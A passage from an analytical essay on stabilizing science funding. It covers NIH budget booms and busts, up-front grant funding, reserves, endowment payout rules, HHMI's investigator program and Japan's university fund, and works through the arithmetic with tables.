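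The predictions have a correlation of 0.83 with actual success rates. They average 23.7 percent, compared with an actual average of 23.6 percent, and they reproduce the collapse after the doubling. This is limited evidence for the model, because Berg fitted the applications formula to much of the same history, and one large drop can dominate a correlation. The years after Berg posted the first version in 2016 provide a better test. NIH's budget rose by 29.7 percent between 2015 and 2019, but the success rate rose only from 18.3 to 20.1 percent. The model reproduced this without refitting, though its applications formula went wrong in 2022.

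### Would steady growth have funded 35,000 more grants?

In an editorial in *Science*, Berg used the model to argue for steady growth. According to ASBMB's *Sustained funding* (2016), growth of 7 percent a year could have funded 35,000 more grants than NIH made. ASBMB, a society of biochemists that Berg once led, planned to use the model in its lobbying.

The article is unclear about which years this covers. It dates the doubling from 1998 through 2002 and refers to "the same time period", but it also mentions the flat budgets that followed. The period cannot be the doubling alone, because 7 percent growth would have given NIH less money in each of those years and only $19.2 billion in 2003, compared with the actual $27.2 billion.

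The period is most likely 1998 to 2015, since 2015 was the last full year before Berg wrote. Growing the 1998 budget by 7 percent a year gives $43.2 billion in 2015, far above the actual $30.3 billion. But the steady path stays below the actual budget until 2010, so the totals for 1999 to 2015 are close: $451 billion on the steady path and $462 billion in the Congressional Research Service figures. A rate of 7.2 percent would have matched the actual total, so Berg may have chosen 7 percent to keep spending about the same. In 2024 dollars, the steady path costs about 5 percent less, $698 billion compared with $734 billion, because more of its money comes after prices have risen.

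If total spending is about the same, the extra grants would have to come from smoother budgets. In a model with four-year grants, smoother budgets can add almost none, because the awards made in any four consecutive years add up to the number of grants that the last year's budget can support. Smoothing affects the timing of awards much more than their total number.

The table below shows the number of new awards under both budgets. It uses Berg's assumptions and starts from 7,080 awards a year, NIH's average for 1995–1998.

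| Years | Actual budget, modeled | 7% growth, modeled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | 58,000 | 42,000 | −16,000 |
| 2004–2015 | 121,000 | 133,000 | +12,000 |
| 1999–2015 | 179,000 | 175,000 | −4,000 |

Steady growth produces slightly fewer awards over the whole period. It produces more only if the count begins after the doubling, which leaves out the years when the doubling paid for more grants. Even then, the gain is about a third of 35,000.

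One way to isolate the effect of smoother funding is to give the steady path the same real total that NIH actually received. That requires real growth of just under 4 percent a year and yields about 5,000 (3 percent) more awards. Even this small gain is partly due to where the count stops, since many grants made near the end would still need money after 2015.

The figure of 35,000 may instead come from comparing modeled awards with actual ones. Using NIH's actual budgets, this simple version of the model gives about 15,400 new awards in 2003, when NIH made 10,393. Berg attributes the gap to large team projects. If Berg compared modeled awards under steady growth with actual awards, those team projects would exaggerate the benefit of steady growth. A different time span or starting point could also explain the figure.

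Steady growth does make the number of new awards more even from year to year. With the actual budgets, new awards in the model fall by 35 percent in 2004, while with steady growth of 7 percent they never fall by more than 4 percent in a year. This matters to a scientist whose grant ends in a bad year, and it is a sounder argument for steady growth than the 35,000 grants.

### Promises in Germany and Britain

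Germany has promised long-term growth in research funding for two decades. Under its Pact for Research and Innovation, the federal and state governments agree on yearly increases for the country's main research funding agency, the DFG, and for four large groups of research institutes: Max Planck, Helmholtz, Leibniz and Fraunhofer. Funding rose by 3 percent a year for 2006–2010, 5 percent for 2011–2015 and 3 percent for 2016–2020. The current agreement promises 3 percent a year from 2021 to 2030. Few research budgets are set for that long, which is enough time for a doctorate and a first postdoctoral post.

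The German pact protects institutes from annual budget disputes, but it doesn't adjust their promised increases for inflation. While inflation was low, 3 percent a year brought real growth. Then consumer prices rose by about 22 percent between 2020 and 2025. An institute that received every promised increase in those years got 16 percent more money but lost about 5 percent of its purchasing power. A funder that can't afford to cover inflation in full could share the risk with laboratories by promising a fixed increase plus, say, half of any inflation above 3 percent.

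Britain's research funding has been less steady. In its 2004 ten-year framework for science, the government said public spending on research would grow at least as fast as the economy. The plan lasted until the first serious pressure on public finances. In 2010, after the financial crisis and a change of government, a spending review froze the main science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years, so inflation reduced its value.

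The Labour Party promised ten-year budgets for key research institutions before it won the 2024 election. In office, it has reserved them for selected activities that need long-term certainty. The 2025 spending review set the overall research budget only as far as 2029–30. Limiting the promise makes it cheaper to keep, but it also means any later squeeze on funding will hit research without a ten-year budget harder.

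### Laws that authorize money without providing it

American research laws often set large growth targets without committing anyone to fund them. Congress first authorizes a program, usually setting a ceiling on its spending, and then decides each year in a separate appropriations law how much to provide. A 2002 law authorized doubling the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most non-medical academic science, to $9.8 billion in 2007, but Congress appropriated about $5.9 billion. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in 2024, and the agency received about $9.1 billion. Both budgets were about 40 percent below the authorized level. A university that hired in expectation of either increase would have planned for more money than Congress provided.

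Congress has kept some of these promises. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 authorized $4.8 billion for a few NIH research programs over ten years, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress appropriated every dollar. This was probably in part because the money did not count against the legal limits on yearly spending, so it did not compete with other programs. But the law set a different amount for each year, so keeping the promise still produced a boom and bust, which could have been foreseen in 2016. The amounts rose from $496 million in 2022 to $1,085 million in 2023, then dropped to $407 million in 2024 and $127 million in 2025. The 2025 drop of $280 million was slightly more than the whole decline in NIH's budget that year.

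ITIF's *Healthy Funding* includes options for making growth more dependable, such as permanent appropriations for NIH, a separate research fund to supplement its yearly budget, and mandatory spending, which continues without a yearly vote. These would remove some of the uncertainty, but mandatory funding can also expire. NIH already gets mandatory funding for type 1 diabetes research, and current law provides it only until December 31, 2026.

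Between 2015 and 2023, NIH's budget grew fairly steadily, by about 3 percent a year after inflation, without any general promise that it would. Then growth stopped, and by 2026 the budget had lost 9 percent of its purchasing power. Laboratories could not have known in 2022 whether the increases would last one more year or ten. ACT for NIH's *FY2024 Success Rates for the Eight Largest NIH Institutes* (2025) reports a success rate of 18.5 percent in 2024. That was almost the same as in 2015, although NIH's budget could buy 21 percent more research.

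### The danger of promising endless growth

That flat success rate points to the main objection to a growth promise, which is that the field may expand to absorb any growth the funder offers. Bourne (2013), in *The writing on the wall*, argues that growth of about 9 percent a year between 1970 and 1998 left American biomedicine dependent on expansion. Alberts and colleagues also blame the expectation of growth, and say that because the funding system has no built-in regulator, laboratories quickly absorb each increase and then need a larger one. On this view, a reliable promise could be worse than an unreliable one, because universities would build and hire with more confidence.

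If laboratories train as many people as they find useful, the number of scientists seeking to run their own will grow faster than any budget a government could afford for long. Suppose a scientist runs a laboratory for 30 years and trains a doctoral student every two years. If a fifth of those 15 graduates go on to run laboratories, the scientist has three successors. Funding all three would require the number of laboratories to triple every 30 years, which takes real growth of 3.7 percent a year. Real growth of 2 percent leaves room for 1.8 successors per scientist, and 3 percent for 2.4. A budget that only keeps up with inflation leaves room for one.

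The best reply is to keep the promise of steady growth and set the number of trainees separately. American laboratories now decide how many students to take largely by how much help their projects need. Alberts and colleagues point out that the number of students paid from research grants has grown unchecked, while the number on training grants and fellowships has long stayed constant. They propose gradually moving all graduate students onto training grants and fellowships, so that a larger research budget no longer automatically creates more trainees. Foreign students would lose out unless the government also changed the rules that bar them from training grants. In *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, Bourne likewise wants to separate training programs from research programs, to stop laboratories from recruiting students as cheap labor.

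A funder could use its growth target to set the number of doctoral places. If a field has 1,000 researchers, 3 percent leave each year and funding grows 2 percent a year after inflation, the field has 50 openings a year. If 60 percent of its doctoral graduates want to stay, it should train about 83 a year. The estimate will be rough, because nobody knows how many people will leave the field or join it from others, but the funder can correct it every few years.

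Getting scientists to accept such limits is harder. According to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*, about 30 scientific leaders who reviewed the proposals of Alberts and colleagues agreed on the problems but not the solutions, and cutting the number of doctoral students was especially controversial. Bourne worries most about thoughtful opponents who know from experience that working with young scientists leads to discoveries. Alberts and colleagues would have laboratories replace the students' work by employing more staff scientists, who are permanent employees rather than trainees. Staff scientists cost more than students, so the same budget would pay for fewer people, but beginning students are expensive too, because they often take a long time to become productive.

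## Paying for grants up front and keeping a reserve

A funder that cannot promise steady growth can still limit how much a budget shock affects new grants. It can pay for grants up front instead of in yearly instalments, or build a reserve in good years and spend it in bad ones. Both can soften a cut equally well, but up-front funding ties up far more money.

### How each method absorbs a cut

Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 units a year and makes four-year grants that cost one unit a year. If it pays in yearly instalments, it spends 75 units on grants from earlier years and uses the other 25 to start 25 new grants. If it pays up front, it owes nothing on earlier grants, but each new grant costs four units, so it again starts 25. With a steady budget, the two methods support the same amount of research.

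When a permanent cut reduces both budgets by 10 percent, the instalment funder has 15 units left after its commitments, so its new awards fall by 40 percent, as the Rule of τ predicts. The up-front funder has 90 units to spend and starts 22.5 grants, a fall of 10 percent.

| Year after the cut | New grants, instalments | Running grants, instalments | New grants, up front | Running grants, up front |
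|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 90 | 22.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 90 | 22.5 | 95 |
| 3 | 25 | 90 | 22.5 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 90 | 22.5 | 90 |

Both funders start 90 grants over the four years instead of 100, so up-front funding doesn't save any grants. It spreads the loss evenly, so that applicants in the first year don't bear all of it, and it gives laboratories four years to shrink.

The difference is greater for a deep cut. After a 40 percent cut, the instalment funder owes 75 units and has only 60. The up-front funder can still start 15 grants, and every running project already has its money.

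Up-front funding also prevents the swings that can follow a one-year windfall. If the budget rises by 40 units for one year, a funder that pays up front starts 10 extra grants and owes nothing on them later. NIH used up-front funding this way before 2025. According to Berg, NIH created its New Innovator awards in the middle of a budget year, when it could not guarantee further money, and has generally paid for them up front ever since. The National Institute on Aging also paid for many grants up front while its budget was growing fast.

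### The cost of switching

A funder that switches from instalments to up-front funding must pay the remaining instalments on its old grants while paying for new ones in full. The table shows what happens if it switches all at once and its budget stays at 100 units.

| Year | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Running grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
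| 1 | 75 | 25 | 6.25 | 81.25 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 68.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 18.75 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 81.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 93.75 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 |

The funder makes 37.5 fewer grants, or one and a half years of awards. New awards recover in year 4, but the number of running projects falls by as much as 37.5 percent and stays below its old level until year 7. A laboratory would experience a severe bust even though the budget never fell.

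The 37.5 missing grants would have cost 150 units, the same amount that is prepaid on running grants once the switch is complete. A critic quoted in Roll Call's *Budget maneuvers expected to reduce NIH funding opportunities* (2025) described such money as "put in escrow". The funder gets this money back only if it returns to paying in instalments.

Switching n-year grants to up-front payment costs (n − 1)/2 years of awards, which is half a year for two-year grants and two years for five-year grants. A funder can therefore get some of the benefit at a lower cost by switching its shortest grants first.

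Switching gradually spreads out the cost but doesn't reduce it. If the budget grows by 5 units a year and the funder spends all the growth on prepayment, it can finish the switch in seven years and never start fewer than 25 grants a year. But the funder will have added no grants with seven years of growth. A new program avoids the slump because it has no old grants to pay for. With 100 units a year, it can start 25 prepaid grants every year from the start and have 100 projects running by the fourth year.

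### The switch at NIH

NIH began partly switching to up-front funding in 2025, with a nearly level budget. By Berg's count, up-front grants took $1.40 billion in fiscal 2024, or 16.2 percent of the money for grants that had to compete for an award, including renewals. In fiscal 2025 they took $3.61 billion, or 30.1 percent. The number of R01 grants that NIH funded this way rose from 21 to 743.

The administration described up-front funding as a policy of setting aside half of the money for competing research project grants, but it was also an easy way to meet a spending deadline, because one approval can use up four years' worth of money. According to AAMC, NIH's grant spending from May through July 2025 ran about 20 percent behind the previous year, and the agency relied on up-front funding in the last three months to use up its budget.

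The official figures in NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* show a steep drop in the success rate for research project grants:

| Fiscal year | Applications | Competing awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

Total spending on these grants rose by 3 percent in 2025, so a smaller budget cannot explain the drop. Applications rose by 13 percent, which accounts for about a third of the drop, and the fall in awards accounts for the rest.

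Up-front funding probably caused most of that drop. Judging by Berg's percentages, NIH committed about $1 billion more to the later years of grants in 2025 than in 2024. At the average grant size of 2024, that money would have paid for one year of about 1,650 grants, nearly four-fifths of the drop of 2,104 awards. This estimate is rough because Berg's percentages cover all grants to outside institutions, not just research projects.

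Some fields lost much more than others. ACT for NIH's *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026) reports that new grants fell by 44.6 percent for Alzheimer's disease and aging and by 21.2 percent for cancer. Early-career and established scientists saw similar declines. The share of R01 applicants who won at least one grant fell from 26 to 19 percent among those within ten years of their degree and from 27 to 20 percent among established investigators, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

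### Berg's forecast and the limit set by Congress

Berg extended his model to estimate how up-front funding would affect the number of new NIH awards in fiscal 2026. NIH would owe no instalments on the grants it prepaid in 2025, which by itself would raise the number of new awards from 9,136 to 9,751. If NIH then kept up-front funding at its 2025 share instead of returning to the 2024 share, it would make about 970 fewer awards, for a net loss of roughly 350. The estimate assumes that half of the up-front grants last two years and half last four.

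Berg estimates that a 4 percent budget increase would offset the loss of 970 awards. NIH would need another 2.7 percent to keep up with research costs. The 100-unit example suggests that an increase of about 2.5 percent would offset the loss, because each 1 percent added to the budget raises the money for new awards by 4 percent. Congress increased the budget by 0.9 percent for 2026, according to ACT for NIH's *NIH Funding Process*, which is less than either estimate of the offset.

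Congress chose to limit the practice instead. In August 2025 Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee that writes spending bills, told Roll Call that Congress could not stop the administration from paying for grants up front. Six months later, Congress passed a law restricting it. Section 240 of the 2026 spending act, reproduced in AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*, barred NIH from committing more money to the later years of grants than it had in 2025. This stopped the switch from going further but did not reverse it. An earlier Senate version would have used the lower 2024 level. According to Berg, negotiators changed the year, apparently because the White House budget office insisted.

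NIH has not yet published its success rate for 2026, so the best evidence is AAMC's count of awards. NIH made 15,680 competing grants of all types in 2026, only 2 percent fewer than in 2024, after a 19 percent drop in 2025. It spent an estimated $1.9 billion on research project grants paid up front, slightly less than in 2025. These made up 22 percent of competing research project grants. More than half were R21s, which are relatively cheap to prepay because they are small exploratory grants that last two years.

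The recovery fits the arithmetic, since a funder that stops increasing the share it pays up front begins to benefit from the grants it has already prepaid. We can't use it to test Berg's forecast, which covers only research project grants. AAMC also reports that the total number of grants, including yearly renewals, fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. This drop overstates the loss of active projects, because a prepaid grant is counted only once, even if it runs for several years.

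The administration has proposed paying for all new research project grants up front in fiscal 2027. With a roughly level budget, this would bring back the slump on a larger scale, and ACT for NIH reports that NIH expects new grants and success rates to fall further. In June 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill without the 2026 limit, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*. A coalition convened by AAMC later praised the full committee for including safeguards on multiyear funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 16. Three days later, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described both budgets and protective language as unsettled, with temporary funding due to expire on December 11.

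### Who benefits from flexibility

NIH argues that up-front funding gives it more flexibility, because earlier projects no longer take up most of each year's budget. It adds that a greater share of the money will become available for new research each year, which is true but can mislead, because a greater share doesn't necessarily fund more grants. In the 100-unit example, the share available for new grants rises from 25 percent to 100 percent, but the number of new grants stays at 25 because each costs four times as much up front.

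Paying up front does let the agency change direction faster. It can move its entire budget to a new field in one year without cutting off any current project, whereas an agency that pays in instalments can move only a quarter of its budget unless it ends grants early.

Researchers gain less from upfront payment. They can spend the money faster and no longer depend on yearly renewals, but Berg reports that NIH has historically approved 98 to 99 percent of those renewals. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) notes that NIH has "no legal obligation" to pay for later years of an instalment grant, so prepayment could matter more if the agency stopped routinely renewing grants.

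Prepayment doesn't fully protect a grant either, because the money stays in the Treasury until the laboratory spends it, and the government can end the grant before then. Prepaying also increases the unspent sum that a termination can take away. By April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 NIH grants that together had $539 million unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it later reinstated many grants.

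Critics object to the flexibility that NIH values. Berg points out that the administration proposed up-front funding together with a 40 percent budget cut, and he suspects it was a pretext for shrinking support for outside scientists. He also connects it to Project 2025, a conservative policy plan that suggested turning NIH's grants budget into block grants to the states. Making that switch would be easier if NIH began a year with few commitments.

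The arithmetic supports part of this argument. With instalments, a 40 percent cut would force NIH to break promises to thousands of working scientists, who would complain to Congress. With up-front funding, the cut would fall on people who had not yet won grants, who are harder to organize. Commitments to pay future instalments therefore protect a program politically, though they make its new awards less stable. This does not prove what the administration intended, and a well-meaning funder would gain the same freedom. Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reports that senators of both parties were drafting language to keep the White House from exerting political influence on NIH's grants. Such rules address the critics' worry more directly than the choice of payment method does.

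### A smaller reserve can do the same work

A funder that is allowed to save money can soften a cut without prepaying its grants. Suppose the instalment funder's budget falls permanently from 100 to 90 units, and it wants to start 22.5 grants a year, as the up-front funder does. Its payments will be 97.5 units in the first year, 95 in the second and 92.5 in the third, before settling at 90. It needs a reserve of 7.5 + 5 + 2.5 = 15 units to cover the shortfall.

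Full up-front funding ties up 150 units to produce the same result. With four-year grants, the reserve must be one and a half times the yearly cut, so a 40 percent cut requires 60 units. The reserve must reach 150 units only if it has to cover every remaining grant payment after the budget drops to zero. Up-front funding is therefore worth its full cost mainly when a program might lose all its money or the law prevents the funder from saving.

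NIH generally cannot save money from one year to the next, but a foundation usually can. A foundation could keep a reserve of 15 to 30 percent of its yearly budget, which would be enough to manage a permanent cut of 10 to 20 percent. The reserve would only give it time to reduce spending in an orderly way, whereas the returns on an endowment can support research indefinitely.

### A stabilization payment during the ramp-up

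In Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen proposed building a reserve outside the agency by adding a stabilization payment to each research grant. Universities would have to put these payments into a fund and use it for bridge funding when research spending levels off. Bridge funding is short-term support that keeps a research group together between grants. They did not specify the size of the payment or the conditions for using the money.

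We can test the idea with a payment of 3 percent. Suppose a budget rises from 100 to 200 units in five equal steps and then stays there, as in the earlier equal-step plan. The funder takes the payment out of its budget during the five years of growth and then stops.

| Year | Budget | Paid into reserve | New grants without the payment | New grants with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 3.6 | 45 | 41.4 |
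| 2 | 140 | 4.2 | 45 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 160 | 4.8 | 45 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 180 | 5.4 | 45 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.0 | 65 | 60.8 |
| 6 | 200 | 0 | 45 | 50.4 |
| 7 | 200 | 0 | 45 | 44.4 |
| 8 | 200 | 0 | 45 | 44.4 |

The payments add up to 24 units, or 12 percent of the final yearly budget. Even before anyone spends this money, ending the payment frees 6 units for grants in year 6, so new awards fall by 17 percent that year instead of 31 percent. They fall by another 12 percent in year 7.

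Over years 6 to 8 the funder starts about 43 fewer grants than it would have at the year 5 rate. If each missing grant leaves one group without support, 24 units could cover a little over half of each group's normal costs for a year. That might be enough to keep a laboratory's most experienced staff while its head applies again.

The reserve would run out soon after the second year if the budget lost 10.9 percent of its value over three years, as NIH's did after the doubling. The shortfall would be about 7 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 22 in the third, and the 22-unit gap would remain after the reserve was gone.

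### Who should hold the money

Universities know which groups are worth saving and can act within weeks. They can also hold money that an agency would have to spend by the end of the year. But a single university's fund may be too small to be useful. A university with ten grants of $500,000 a year would collect $750,000 over five years from a 3 percent payment, enough to fund one and a half groups fully for a year. If four of its groups lost their grants together, it could cover only about three-eighths of a year for each. A pool shared by many universities would be less likely to run short, because their grants end at different times.

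University funds also have a timing problem. In the table, a group that gets a one-year bridge in year 6 must compete again in year 7, when there are fewer new grants. Only a group bridged in year 8 reaches the recovery in year 9, when the many grants from year 5 end. Bridge funding works best when the shortage is brief, or when a group narrowly missed a grant for reasons that a second application could fix.

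The funder itself can do more with the same money, because it can make new grants. If it holds the 24 units, it can start 50 grants every year from year 6 on, the most that a budget of 200 can sustain. This takes about 5 units from the reserve in year 7, 11 in year 8 and none after that, which leaves about 8 for bridge funding. A foundation should therefore hold the reserve itself and use most of it to keep new awards steady. A government agency that cannot save would do better to pay into an independent pool than to leave the money with each university.

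### What should release it

The funder needs to decide when it will release the reserve before the ramp-up begins. Otherwise universities may treat the reserve as ordinary income and hire against it, which would add to the fixed costs that make a bust worse. The total budget is a poor trigger because new awards can fall while the budget is still rising, as happened at the National Institute on Aging in 2002. A better rule would be to open the reserve when new-award money, after inflation, is more than 10 percent below its highest level in the previous three years. In the table, this rule would open the reserve in years 6, 7 and 8 and close it in year 9.

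A second rule could limit bridge funding to groups whose renewal applications scored just below the cutoff, and pay half their normal cost for no more than 12 months. At that rate, bridging all 43 groups in the example would cost about 22 units. Without a time limit, the first groups to lose their grants could use up the reserve before others needed it.

Bridge funding already exists on a small scale. NIH's R56 awards give a year or two of funding to some projects that narrowly miss an R01 grant, and AAMC reports that universities use past funding patterns to plan how much to spend on researchers who are between grants. How often bridged groups later win grants is a poor measure of whether bridge funding works, because funders choose groups that were already likely to succeed. A fairer test would compare groups just above the cutoff for a bridge award with those just below it, and count how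 many kept their staff as well as how many won another grant.

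## Funding from an endowment

An endowment is meant to keep paying for research from its investment returns, whereas a reserve eventually runs out. A government or donor gives the capital once, and trustees then set each year's budget with a payout rule, a formula for how much of the endowment to spend. The program therefore doesn't depend on a yearly vote or a donor's continued interest.

Funding from an endowment depends on financial markets. A crash can cut a fund's capital by a third, and crashes often come in recessions, when governments and other donors are also short of money. Politicians can reduce the income by taxing it. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Endowment, Donations Rise—but the University Runs a Deficit*, the endowment paid $2.5 billion toward Harvard's budget in the year to June 2025, and the tax on its investments could soon reach $300 million a year or more.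 A tax of $300 million would equal 12 percent of that payment.

### How a payout rule absorbs a market fall

The simplest payout rule is to spend a fixed share of the capital each year. A $10 billion fund that pays out 4.5 percent spends $450 million. If it loses 30 percent of its capital, spending drops to $315 million the next year, and laboratories suffer the same bust the endowment was supposed to prevent.

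A smoothing rule sets spending partly by what the fund spent last year:

S(t) = w × S(t−1) + (1 − w) × p × K(t)

Here S is spending, K is the capital at the start of the year, p is the payout rate and w is the weight on last year's spending. With a weight of 70 percent, the fund spends 0.7 × $450 million + 0.3 × $315 million, or about $410 million. Spending falls by 9 percent instead of 30 percent.

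If the capital returns to $10 billion one year later, spending rises to $422 million and then climbs back toward $450 million. If the loss persists, spending keeps falling. In the table, the remaining capital is assumed to earn 4.5 percent a year after inflation, and all amounts are in constant prices.

| Year after the loss | Spending with smoothing ($ million) | Share of capital spent | Spending without smoothing ($ million) |
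|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 5.9% | 315 |
| 2 | 380 | 5.5% | 315 |
| 3 | 358 | 5.2% | 315 |
| 5 | 331 | 4.9% | 315 |
| 10 | 306 | 4.6% | 315 |
| Eventually | 299 | 4.5% | 315 |

During the decline the fund spends about $350 million more than it earns, and it never gets that money back. From the eighth year on, it spends less than it would have without smoothing, eventually 5 percent less. This loss seems modest compared with the benefit of spreading the cut over several years. To limit the damage from repeated losses, the fund could also cap the share of capital it spends each year. A 5.5 percent cap would reduce first-year spending to $385 million.

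Another common rule applies the payout rate to the average capital of the last three years. In the same crash, spending would fall to $405 million in the first year, about $360 million in the second, and about $315 million in the third. Laboratories get nearly the same protection in the first year, but the full cut reaches them by the third.

Smoothing also makes spending grow more gradually in good times. If the fund's capital rises by 30 percent, its spending rises by only 9 percent, to $491 million.

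If the fund pays for four-year grants in instalments, even a 9 percent fall cuts its money for new awards by 36 percent, by the Rule of τ. Without smoothing, the $135 million fall would be larger than the $112.5 million the fund normally has for new awards, so it could not pay all the instalments it had promised. An endowed funder still has to manage its commitments, but its trustees can spend extra capital for a few years to cover them if the payout rule allows it.

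### The Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit, runs one of the world's largest research endowments. HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the years ended August 31, 2025 and 2024* (2025) put its net assets at $27.6 billion, up from $15.7 billion in HHMI's *2011 Annual Report*. HHMI generally accepts no donations, so its investments pay for nearly everything it does.

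HHMI's investments earned $3.1 billion in fiscal 2025, and it spent $1.05 billion, or 4.1 percent of the capital it started the year with. Its capital grew by 6 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, but its spending fell slightly from 2024 to 2025. Few budgets that depend on annual appropriations would have stayed so level when so much money was available.

HHMI cannot cash in $16.9 billion of its investments within a year, because much of its money is in private companies, property and similar holdings. The remaining $11.5 billion would cover about 11 years of spending, so this is not a problem at HHMI's current size, but it would matter more to a fund that spent its capital faster. Fund managers also have to estimate the value of private holdings, so the capital figure in a payout rule may be slow to reflect a crash.

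US tax rules class HHMI as a medical research organization, which generally has to spend at least 3.5 percent of its endowment on research each year. Most private foundations must pay out about 5 percent. As a rough guide, 3.5 percent of HHMI's opening capital in fiscal 2025 was $895 million, somewhat less than its total spending. Such a minimum never prevents a fund from spending more during a crash, but after a long rise in the market it can force the fund to expand faster than its trustees would choose.

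HHMI spends most of its money on scientists it employs directly. These investigators stay at their own universities, and HHMI pays the universities for laboratory space. An appointment lasts seven years, and HHMI can renew it any number of times. If HHMI does not renew it, the investigator gets two years of phase-out support. A scientist who joins in 2026 can therefore plan on some support until 2035, and one who loses the appointment has time to find other money before the laboratory has to close.

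*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) gives the best account of how HHMI reviews its investigators. It covers scientists appointed in the 1990s, when most first appointments lasted five years. At the end of a term, investigators submitted their five most notable papers and a short research plan, then defended their work before a panel of leading scientists from outside HHMI. HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review, and a scientist's publication record made no significant difference to the outcome. At the second review it ended 28 percent, and scientists with stronger records were significantly more likely to stay.

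### Comparing HHMI investigators with similar scientists

Azoulay and colleagues asked whether these terms led to better science than NIH grants, which fund a defined project for three to five years and are hard to renew after a failure. Simply comparing HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists would mislead, because HHMI picks scientists who are already doing unusually well. Before their appointments, its investigators had published more than twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent as the comparison group.

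The study began with 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on NIH funding. The economists removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

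HHMI investigators published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they would have without the appointment. They published 55 percent more papers in the most-cited 5 percent and 97 percent more in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This supports the idea that they took greater risks, because merely picking rising stars should not have increased their failures. Their papers also covered newer topics and moved further from their earlier work.

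The size of the effect is uncertain. The study's margin of error for the increase in top papers runs from about 23 to 215 percent, and a simpler before-and-after comparison gives an increase of 44 percent. The blog Nintil suspects that the headline effect is too large to be true. HHMI's panels may also have spotted promise that does not show up in publication records, and weighting cannot correct for that.

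HHMI investigators also had more money than the NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar, so part of the gain may come from larger budgets. The result may not apply to ordinary scientists, since both groups were elite. The reviews also take so much of leading scientists' time that the quality of reviewing could fall if the program became much larger.

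### Stable income and long appointments

Azoulay and colleagues tested the terms HHMI offers, but their study cannot show whether those terms require an endowment. A government agency could also offer long appointments with a lenient first review, and a foundation with an endowment could instead make one-year grants for narrowly defined projects.

The timing of the effect suggests that the terms, or the extra money, mattered more than protection from a bust. The two groups' output began to diverge four to five years after the appointments, roughly between 1997 and 2000. NIH's budget was growing fast for most of that period, so the comparison scientists were not yet short of grants. A stronger test would compare scientists on equally long and generous appointments, some paid from an endowment and others from a yearly budget.

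Stable income still matters, because it makes long appointments safer to promise. If a funder spends its whole budget on seven-year appointments and a seventh of them end each year, then by the Rule of τ, a 9 percent budget cut removes 63 percent of the money for new and renewed appointments. To spread a permanent cut evenly over seven years, the funder needs a reserve of three times the yearly cut, twice what it would need with four-year grants. A two-year phase-out adds to the cost. An agency that wants to copy HHMI's terms therefore has to pay for appointments up front, hold a large reserve, or accept that a small cut could close the program to newcomers for years.

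### Japan's borrowed endowment

Governments have tried endowments too. The largest is Japan's ¥10 trillion university fund, worth about $63 billion at the exchange rate of March 2026. It is meant to give a few universities the kind of investment income that Harvard and Stanford have. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *FY2025 Annual Report*, the fund can pay out up to ¥300 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, and only from investment gains. It should have its intended mix of investments by March 2032 at the latest, and its target will then be to earn at least 3 percent a year more than inflation.

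The fund began investing in March 2022 and lost money in its first full year. It has done well since, earning 10.7 percent in the year to March 2026, when it held ¥12.25 trillion. But by then it had approved only ¥78.7 billion in grants, about a tenth of its ¥757 billion in realized profits.

The main reason for this caution is that the government lent the fund about ¥8.9 trillion of its original ¥10 trillion. If it still owes the whole loan, a 30 percent loss would reduce its assets to ¥8.6 trillion, less than its debt. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which runs the fund, has so far kept more than half of the money in bonds and is gradually moving into riskier assets. A borrowed endowment can support research only with what it earns beyond the cost of its loans, and it must build up its own capital before it can safely keep spending during a crash.

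The government still controls who gets the money. The education minister certifies each university and approves its reform plan, and a government meeting sets the total for grants each year. Tohoku University qualified first. The Institute of Science Tokyo followed with a 25-year plan and about ¥12.4 billion for the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Ministry OKs Institute of Science Tokyo’s Enhancement Plan* (2026). Kyoto University became the third in July 2026, with about ¥20 billion. Kyoto's plan replaces small independent research units with a more open system of departments, according to Jiji Press' *Kyoto Univ. Becomes 3rd Eligible for State Aid* (2026).

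These universities may get steadier income than from yearly budgets, but they have had to reorganize to get it. In November 2025, as part of a set of urgent measures, the government also widened the fund's uses to include paying for universities to recruit early-career researchers from overseas. The sum was only ¥0.4 billion, but the change shows how easily a government can give an existing fund a new task.

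### Australia's Medical Research Future Fund

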